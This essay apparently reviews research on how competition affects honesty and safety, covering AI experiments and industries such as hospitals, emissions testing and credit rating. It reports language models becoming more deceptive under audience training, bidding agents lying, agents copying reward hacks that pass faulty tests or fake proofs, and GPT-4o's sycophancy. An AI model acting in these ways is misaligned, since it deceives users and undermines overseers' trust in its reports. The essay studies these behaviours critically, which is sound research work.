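The paper mostly reports relative increases, which make small changes look large. For example, El and Zou report a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches after text feedback. The rate rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times and flagged the same share for the original and trained models in two of those runs, so the whole increase comes from the third.

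The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent (from about 17 posts to 49), and the three runs produced nearly the same result. In the elections task, disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points whichever model and method El and Zou used. Populist rhetoric was already common in that task, at 27 percent of Qwen's statements and 23 percent of Llama's, and rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

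Llama's social media posts are the exception. Their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent after text feedback, even though the audience liked them better than before.

### Which gains go with which harms

The paper's abstract says that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures belong to different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14 percent rise gained 5.9 points. (Nobody bought anything, so an "increase in sales" means winning 56.3 percent of contests instead of half.)

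The election figures are mismatched too. The abstract sets a 4.9-point gain in vote share beside 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism. The gain came from Llama after text feedback, but the harms came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama produced 26.2 percent more disinformation and 8.5 percent more populism. The social media figures all come from Qwen after text feedback. The abstract El and Zou published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still has the mismatched figures. Matching them correctly weakens the sales result and leaves the election result about as strong as before.

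Even the matched pairs don't show that dishonesty won the contests. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in win rate, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, so even if every one of those won only because it was misleading, more than half of the 5.9-point gain must have come from pitches that weren't flagged. Some of these may have contained exaggerations that GPT-4o missed, but others were probably just better written. Dishonesty could explain more of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, where flagged posts could account for up to 4.8 of the 7.5 points. Comparing how often flagged and unflagged messages won would help to settle this.

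El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. That is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. We can't tell from this result whether false claims caused the preference.

The harms depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four trained models.

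It is also debatable whether this was competition. During training, each model's two messages competed only with each other, and no rival adapted to what the model did. A monopoly that trained a model on its customers' choices would get the same result. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's worry about optimising what is easy to measure more directly than the claim that rivals push one another to give up value. The audience also never saw the original product description or article, so it could not catch a lie. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might be better informed and punish fabrication.

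When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the company blocked the job. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media. A campaign could avoid the block by using an open model, as El and Zou did.

### Agents that learn from a rival

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents bid against each other for a contract. Each agent knew its own true abilities, costs and timelines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said. Afterwards, an agent reviewed the session, including its rival's moves, and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios.

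The agents lied often from the start. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 made a false claim in 64 percent of its turns and won 6 percent of contracts. After one rewrite, it made false claims in 78 percent of its turns and won 48 percent of contracts. Qwen3-Max's rate of false claims rose from 52 to 68 percent, and its share of contracts won rose from 8 to 44 percent.

Agents steered towards honesty also did well, despite the paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract when steered this way, and made false claims in about 40 percent of its turns, compared with 82 percent when it revised its strategy without guidance. But by the paper's count, it made more separate false claims per session, with more than five when steered and fewer than four without guidance. Because the steered agents still lied, the experiment did not test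 whether a truthful bidder could compete.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as "evolutionarily stable", which normally means that once a population behaves in a certain way, a few newcomers who behave differently can't take over. That requires many generations, but these agents rewrote their instructions only once. The researchers limited the agents to one rewrite to keep long-term drift out of the results.

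More training doesn't always produce a visible effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate of lying by 2 percentage points when the training favoured business success and lowered it by 2 when it favoured honesty, but neither change was statistically clear. Another method, fine-tuning the model towards honesty, did make it lie less often.

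### Markets where lying has a cost

The best evidence that rivalry itself matters comes from a simulated shopping site. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write listings for real products while seeing only some of each product's true features. The merchants made up very little when their product was distinctive, but much more when many sellers offered nearly the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Rewording the instructions helped little unless the new wording warned of a penalty, and even that worked only with some models.

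The researchers then let customers complain, which lowered a merchant's star rating and reduced its sales. The site had no information about which claims were true. The lower rating alone barely changed what merchants wrote, apparently because the models didn't connect lost sales with their own behaviour. When a merchant's rating fell, the researchers also asked it, in a short note that didn't mention honesty, to reconsider whatever might have hurt its sales. Combined with the penalty, the note cut the rate of false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

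This experiment ran for six rounds, long enough to see whether the improvement lasted. Merchants that didn't remember the note started lying again each time their rating recovered. When merchants remembered it, the rate of false claims stayed at about 20 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 16 percent for Gemma-3-27B. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, repair kept up with loss and honesty settled well above zero. But no merchant could go out of business or be replaced by a more ruthless one, so the experiment didn't test whether selection would undo the repair.

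A badly designed penalty can also hurt honest sellers, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. A strong penalty on every complaint reduced honest merchants' sales by 9 percent. Yang and colleagues avoided this by ignoring complaints up to the rate an honest seller would normally receive.

Another approach is to let sellers stake money on their claims. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good product costs 6 to make, a poor one costs 2, and anything advertised as good sells for 10. An honest seller makes 4 and a dishonest one makes 8. If the dishonest seller has staked 6 on the claim and a buyer successfully challenges it, the seller loses the stake and makes only 2. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such stakes in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers exploited the market when ratings were the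 only safeguard, and deceived buyers less when stakes were available. The paper cites an earlier experiment with human buyers and AI sellers that had the same result.

Competition might even improve behaviour without a penalty. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems made by rival drug companies. If there are two companies and each one's AI overvalues only its own drug, by 2 points, averaging their valuations raises both drugs by 1 point and so ranks them correctly. Either system alone may rank its own company's drug first when the other is better. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to the user's goals, competition can serve the user about as well as a single perfectly aligned system would. Their simulations agreed with the theory for a version of the model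 in which the user tests every system and then chooses the best.

The result depends on the biases cancelling out. If every company profits from keeping people on its app longer, every mix of their goals contains that bias. The user must also be able to judge how well each system serves them, which El and Zou's audience could not do. These experiments suggest that the effect of competition on honesty depends heavily on whether customers can detect a lie and punish the liar.

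### Cheating that spreads by example

Behaviour can also spread between AI agents that aren't competing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified.

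Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated by writing code that passed the faulty test. Others worked in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a controlled version, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. (Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.)

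Honest agents in these teams didn't lose customers or a prize to cheating ones, so the experiments demonstrate imitation but can't show that competition rewards cheating. They are still relevant to whether losses of value spread and persist. A trait that spreads by selection with a 2 percent advantage needs hundreds of rounds to take over, whereas most of these agents changed their behaviour after seeing one example. A shortcut that one company's agents discover under competitive pressure could therefore spread by imitation to agents that face no such pressure.

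The evidence on whether the cheating persists is mixed. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record within the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Starting again with a new agent is easy and removed most of the effect, but it wouldn't help if the cheat had entered the data used to train the next model. Vaid leaves that possibility open.

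An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

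Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds and was still rising when the experiment stopped. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread from a planted example.

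Something similar has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The agent also recorded the trick in its own memory for future runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. It cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted cheating agents more than it led agents to cheat.

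### What a test of compounding would need

No experiment here follows competing models long enough to tell whether their losses compound. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closest by calculating which types of AI agent would survive many generations of competition. In one game, agents that maximised their own payoff took over the population. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive agents could form stable populations. But the calculation uses a fixed table of how well each type does against the others, so the agents never become more or less deceptive as the competition goes on.

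Researchers could test this directly by extending El and Zou's experiment to retrain Llama ten times, each time against rivals that had also been retrained. If misrepresentation rose by 14 percent of its current level each time, it would go from 2.28 to about 8.5 percent of pitches. If it rose by the same 0.32 points each time, it would reach about 5.5 percent. If only the first round made a difference, it would rise to 2.6 percent and stay there. A single round of training can't distinguish these three patterns, but ten rounds could.

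A control group of models trained on the same audience without rivals would separate the effect of competition from that of training to please the audience. Some audiences should be able to discover false claims and stop buying, since the market experiments suggest that this makes a large difference. Models that lose too many customers should be replaced with copies of the winners, so that selection can act. After the last round, the researchers could remove the rivals, reward accuracy, and measure how much honesty returns and how quickly.

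## What competition did to safety and quality in other industries

Dafoe argued that competition pushes decision makers to cut corners on safety, but one reader objected that it often makes products safer. Parents pay more for safer baby products, and car makers advertise how safe their cars are. Where competition does reduce safety, the reader argued, it is usually because customers don't think the extra safety is worth its price. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took them. By this argument, AI is different only because unsafe AI also endangers people other than its developers and their customers. Without that externality, safety would not be a big problem.

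Dafoe replied that people in a close contest will also accept more danger to themselves to keep up. Both arguments are plausible, and other industries have long enough records to show when each one holds.

### When companies supply enough safety

Askell and colleagues describe three forces that make companies invest in safety. The first is the market, which works if companies know how safe their products are, and if customers can find out and will pay more for safer ones. Companies must also expect to stay in business long enough for their reputation to matter. The second is liability, which makes companies pay for harm they have caused. The third is regulation, which can require a minimum level of safety or make companies publish what they know.

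Each force has gaps. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people who had chosen the cars. Microsoft has asked governments to regulate facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

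### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change that researchers didn't arrange affects some places more than others. England has had two, because its government introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules.

In 1991 the National Health Service (NHS) separated the buyers of hospital care from the sellers. Local health authorities received budgets to buy care, and public hospitals competed for their contracts. These contracts covered prices and the number of treatments but rarely mentioned quality, apart from waiting times. Buyers had no published data to compare how well hospitals treated their patients.

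Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found in *Competition and Quality* that death rates from heart attacks were higher at hospitals with more rivals within a 30-minute drive. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates was widest around 1995, which makes it less likely that sicker patients in crowded areas explain all of it. From 1991 to 1999, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

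The version Propper and colleagues later published in a journal also found that competition shortened waiting times. Hospitals apparently improved what buyers could see and let other things get worse. Heart attack care may therefore make competition's overall effect on quality look worse than it was, because patients in an emergency don't choose between hospitals. Hospitals might have moved staff and money to planned operations, where they could lose business, and average quality could even have risen.

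The second experiment began in 2006. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper. It also published waiting times and, later, figures on deaths and infections.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that after the reform, heart attack deaths fell faster in areas where patients had more hospitals to choose from. Between 2002 and 2008, 13.82 percent of heart attack patients died within 30 days. For each standard deviation of competition, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year after the reform. Over two years, that comes to about six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Before the reform, death rates had followed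 similar trends in areas with more and less competition.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compares outcomes at 162 hospitals before and after a reform that ended price negotiation. Before the reform, patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition. Afterwards, patients in those areas were less likely to die and had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

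These studies measure quality by heart attack deaths, even though hospitals were competing for planned operations. Cooper and colleagues expect competition to improve how a whole hospital is run, and they cite a study in which better-managed hospitals had fewer heart attack deaths. The evidence on planned treatment is less clear. Propper (2018) reviews both reforms in *Competition in health care* and reports that competition had no effect on how patients rated their hip and knee replacements, and that another study found quality, measured by readmissions, had fallen. One study of heart surgery found fewer deaths, while another found no effect on similar patients.

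It is also hard to say which part of the reform helped, because patient choice, fixed prices, published data, private clinics and greater freedom for well-run hospitals were all introduced within a few years. In the *BMJ*, Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the evidence supported the government's plans to extend competition further. A fixed price can do harm if it is too low. Cooper and colleagues cite a study from California in which more competition led to more deaths under fixed prices, apparently because hospitals received too little for treating heart attacks.

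### Drivers who want to pass

New York State also fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests, but competition there seems to have made the tests less reliable. Private garages carry out the tests but earn much more from repairs and servicing. Drivers want their cars to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, this means that each additional rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Across the state,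 this added up to at least 39,000 undeserved passes in four years.

Two comparisons suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Garages that test only one owner's vehicles, such as a city's or a university's, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect of competition also depended on how easy a test was to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that take many miles of driving to become ready again. Cars built up to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, and newer cars with only one. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

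Bennett and colleagues' estimates only partly support their claim that new garages "lead the 'race to the bottom'". Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. But with no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter by almost a full percentage point. They became more lenient than established garages only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average garage had fewer than two.

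Competition probably explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of older kinds of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that competition caused the cheating, because garages choose where to open.

### Raters paid by the companies they rate

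A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Companies that issue debt pay to have it rated and prefer high ratings, while investors use the ratings for free. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Then a third, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

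*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that the rating agency Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others to study the effects of competition. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one calculation, where Fitch was weak, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment-grade") ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong.

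Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the value of a good reputation. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason to stay accurate, but that reason is weaker if rivals will take much of the business. Rating errors also come to light slowly, because many bonds are due ten or even twenty years after agencies first rate them. Companies couldn't have avoided the stricter agencies, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

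Economists disagree about this result. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used a different control for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn's study also covers only corporate bonds, so it provides little evidence about the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

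Competition doesn't always make financial information less accurate. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered, and that competition has positive effects among stock analysts. Those analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and soon find out whether those forecasts were right.

### Airlines under a common safety rule

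A 1978 law ended US government control of airline fares and routes. Fatal accident rates continued to fall over the following decades, even though airlines now competed hard on price and could have been tempted to save money on maintenance and training.

Airline accident rates had been falling before deregulation in 1978 as aircraft and navigation improved, so their continued fall afterward doesn't show that competition made flying safer. Deregulation also left the safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration still certified aircraft, licensed pilots, and could ground an airline that broke the rules. This suggests that companies can compete fiercely on price without sacrificing safety if a regulator holds all of them to the same standard.

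### Why the results differ

| Industry | What customers could judge | Who bore the harm | Price | Quality under more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Prices and waiting times | Patients, who were not the buyers | Negotiated | Worse for heart attacks |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Patients | Fixed | Better for heart attacks, mixed elsewhere |
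| New York emissions tests | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the air | Fixed | Worse |
| Corporate credit ratings | How high the rating was | Investors | Set by the agencies | Worse, but disputed |
| US airlines | Fares and, after a crash, the airline's record | Mainly passengers and crew | Free after 1978 | Accident rates kept falling |

When the price is fixed, providers compete on whatever else the customer cares about. Patients choosing a hospital care partly about good treatment, but drivers with polluting cars want a dishonest test, so a fixed price alone did not protect the quality of New York's emissions tests. The most important factor seems to be whether the person choosing also suffers from poor quality and can recognise it. Patients in the 1990s suffered from poor treatment, but someone else chose the hospital and had little information about its quality.

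Failures also need to be visible and easy to trace. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and investigators usually work out why it happened. But nobody can connect a child's asthma to a particular garage. When a highly rated company defaults, the rating agency can blame bad luck, and it takes many defaults to show otherwise.

Five examples are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since several conditions tend to occur together. Firms also differ in ways the table leaves out. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model, that even a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

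### Whether the losses compounded

The 1990s hospital market is the clearest example of how a loss developed over time. The gap in death rates was widest while the government was promoting competition, and it narrowed after the policy changed. Quality therefore seems to have depended on the level of competition at the time. If earlier losses had caused later ones, the gap would probably have kept growing for a while after 1995.

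But the recovery may have been incomplete. Gaynor and colleagues found that heart attack deaths were still higher in competitive areas shortly before the 2006 reform. This could be a lasting effect of the first market or of the price negotiations that continued after it, or it could reflect other differences between cities and the countryside. The pattern reversed soon after the reform.

The first market lasted six years, until a newly elected government abolished competition for contracts in 1997. Evidence about heart attacks played no part in that decision, because nobody had yet properly measured the market's harmful effect. The first paper by Propper and colleagues on death rates appeared in 2000.

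In New York the problem lasted much longer. Critics warned in the 1970s that private garages would be too lenient, and garages were still passing cars improperly in 2010. That year the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting about 1.5 percent of garages in total. Better technology made cheating harder, but mechanics found new methods, such as plugging the testing equipment into a clean car of the same model. Garages in Atlanta passed 1,400 cars this way in five months.

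Still, the damage seems to have had a limit. Pass rates rose with each additional rival up to about the sixth, but by less each time. About three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, but Bennett and colleagues don't report whether lenient garages were more likely to keep testing, so we can't tell whether selection also contributed.

Regulation appears to have helped with credit ratings as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to win business by inflating ratings.

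These studies support the claim that competition can reward firms for giving up value, but they provide much weaker evidence that the losses compound. Where losses stopped or shrank, the cause usually seems to have been a rule or a change of policy. Competitors rarely restored the standard on their own.

### The same tests for frontier AI

Competition may well improve the quality of AI products when failures are frequent and customers can see them, as with faulty code. It improves quality in Tsoy's model and seems to have done so in English hospitals after 2006.

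Customers find it harder to judge the risk of rare, severe failures. Askell and colleagues point out that passengers can't assess the software in an aircraft, and that complex AI models may be harder still to assess because even their developers can't fully explain what the models do. Customers could wait and see which models cause accidents, but this is a poor strategy if the first serious accident does irreversible harm.

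Much of the harm could also fall on outsiders. A company that buys a powerful model benefits from it, but the victims of a cyberattack that uses the same model may never have dealt with the developer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have so many contributors that courts could not easily assign blame.

Regulation has done much to make aviation and medicine safe, but Askell and colleagues expect AI to be harder to regulate. Regulators need detailed knowledge of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. The experience of airlines is encouraging for AI only if governments can impose and enforce common rules.

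AI safety audits could develop the same problem as New York's garages and the rating agencies. If AI companies can choose and pay the organisations that evaluate their models, the evaluators will have a reason to be lenient, and competition between evaluators could strengthen that incentive. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators or paying them from a common fund. It could also make the tests harder to manipulate, since extra competition had little effect on New York's garages when they tested newer cars under the stricter rule.

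Speed is another difference. The English government took six years to end a form of competition that was probably causing deaths. At the pace Lo and Zhao estimate for AI, 6 to 24 new generations of models would appear in that time. The hospitals also still existed when the policy changed and could improve, whereas the worst kind of AI failure might leave no institutions to change the policy.

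## What AI companies gave up or kept under competition

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023 and have often revised them, so their own documents show much of what changed. A weaker promise counts as value erosion only if the change lowers protection, results at least partly from rivalry, and lasts. Replacing a badly designed rule with a better one fails the first test. Cutting a safeguard to save money fails the second if the company would have done so without any rivals. A mistake corrected within a week fails the third.

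### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. Such policies set out the tests and safeguards a company will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

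In a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a rival's dangerous model would not excuse one of its own. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

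Later versions changed both the promise and the exception.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Pause training or restrict release | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Will delay its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards |
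| July 2026 | No general promise, but would "strongly consider" pausing | As in February |

In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic weakened its promises for the future but kept its filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and its protections against model theft. It turned stricter standards, such as security that can stop state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

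Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn far more criticism than publishing a worrying report. They were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If they were right, the company gave up less protection in practice than on paper.

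### Whether rivals were the reason

Anthropic named competition as the main reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to fall behind if it kept it.

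Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

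Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, put these design flaws first. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. That put pressure on the people assessing the risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company. He also thought the old policy's emphasis on preventing model theft might have drawn effort away from dull, general security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

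The thresholds' ambiguity is a good reason to redraw them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped promising to meet the new standards whatever its rivals did. Karnofsky wrote that a long slowdown might be a good idea if the rest of the field could be relied on to slow down too, which he considered implausible. Rivalry is therefore part of the explanation even in his account.

Money may also be part of the explanation. One reader replied to Karnofsky's post that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive both stood to gain a great deal of money when the company went public. A pause would be expensive even for a company without rivals, and it sounds better to blame competitors than the cost. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

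Critics also dispute what Anthropic had promised. One person who replied to Karnofsky said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said that people had relied on the policy when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to use it, but argued that breaking promises would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also noted that the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold first, while the new version allowed Anthropic to be the first to pass it.

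The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay are close to those in which the formal models predict restraint. The promises do not cover the case in which several companies are nearly level and unsure what the others are doing, which is the most dangerous case in many of the formal models. They also apply only to AI models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security.

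The change has lasted so far. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it wrote that it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic can still decide in each case whether to act on that intention. Of all the changes in these policies, dropping the promise to pause comes closest to passing all three tests, although it weakened a promise about safeguards that did not yet exist.

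In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy to require testing its models for dangerous abilities at least every six months instead of every three. The company reported in its change log that its latest tests had been three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. Less frequent testing could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed for longer, though better tests might make up for the delay. Anthropic did not cite competitors as a reason for the change.

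### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, came out in December 2023 and had no exception for what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI added one, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

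Google DeepMind had revised its Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. It said some safeguards would do little for society unless every relevant developer adopted them, so it recommended them for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exception because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous, and it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to staying more careful than the least careful company.

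OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two companies follow OpenAI's rule and start with a safeguard level of 100. Neither can undercut the other, because each must stay above the other's level. But if a third company without such a rule releases a model with safeguards at 30, the first two could drop to 31, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

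By April 2025, all three companies had an exception for cases where rivals were less careful. The companies may have loosened their policies in response to one another, but a simpler possible explanation is that they were following the same advice. As Karnofsky points out, METR, which helped develop these policies, had recommended such exceptions in 2023. It feared that careful companies would otherwise slow down while careless ones rushed ahead.

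An exception does damage only when somebody uses it. When OpenAI faced a difficult decision about a dangerous model in August 2026, it strengthened its safeguards.

The closest real parallel to the two companies that cut testing short is OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported, also in April 2025, that according to people familiar with OpenAI's testing, the company was giving its staff and outside experts only days to check new models for dangers, compared with months for some earlier models, partly because of competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. If the sources were right, competition helped shorten the tests, but whether this lowered protection depends on how many dangers the shorter tests missed, which outsiders can't measure.

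### Flattery and the safety of children

Frontier safety policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks, but competition could also make companies give up other values, such as honesty with their customers. The clearest example so far is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or distressed. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later and explained in two posts that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the usual tests looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy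 and went ahead with the release, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

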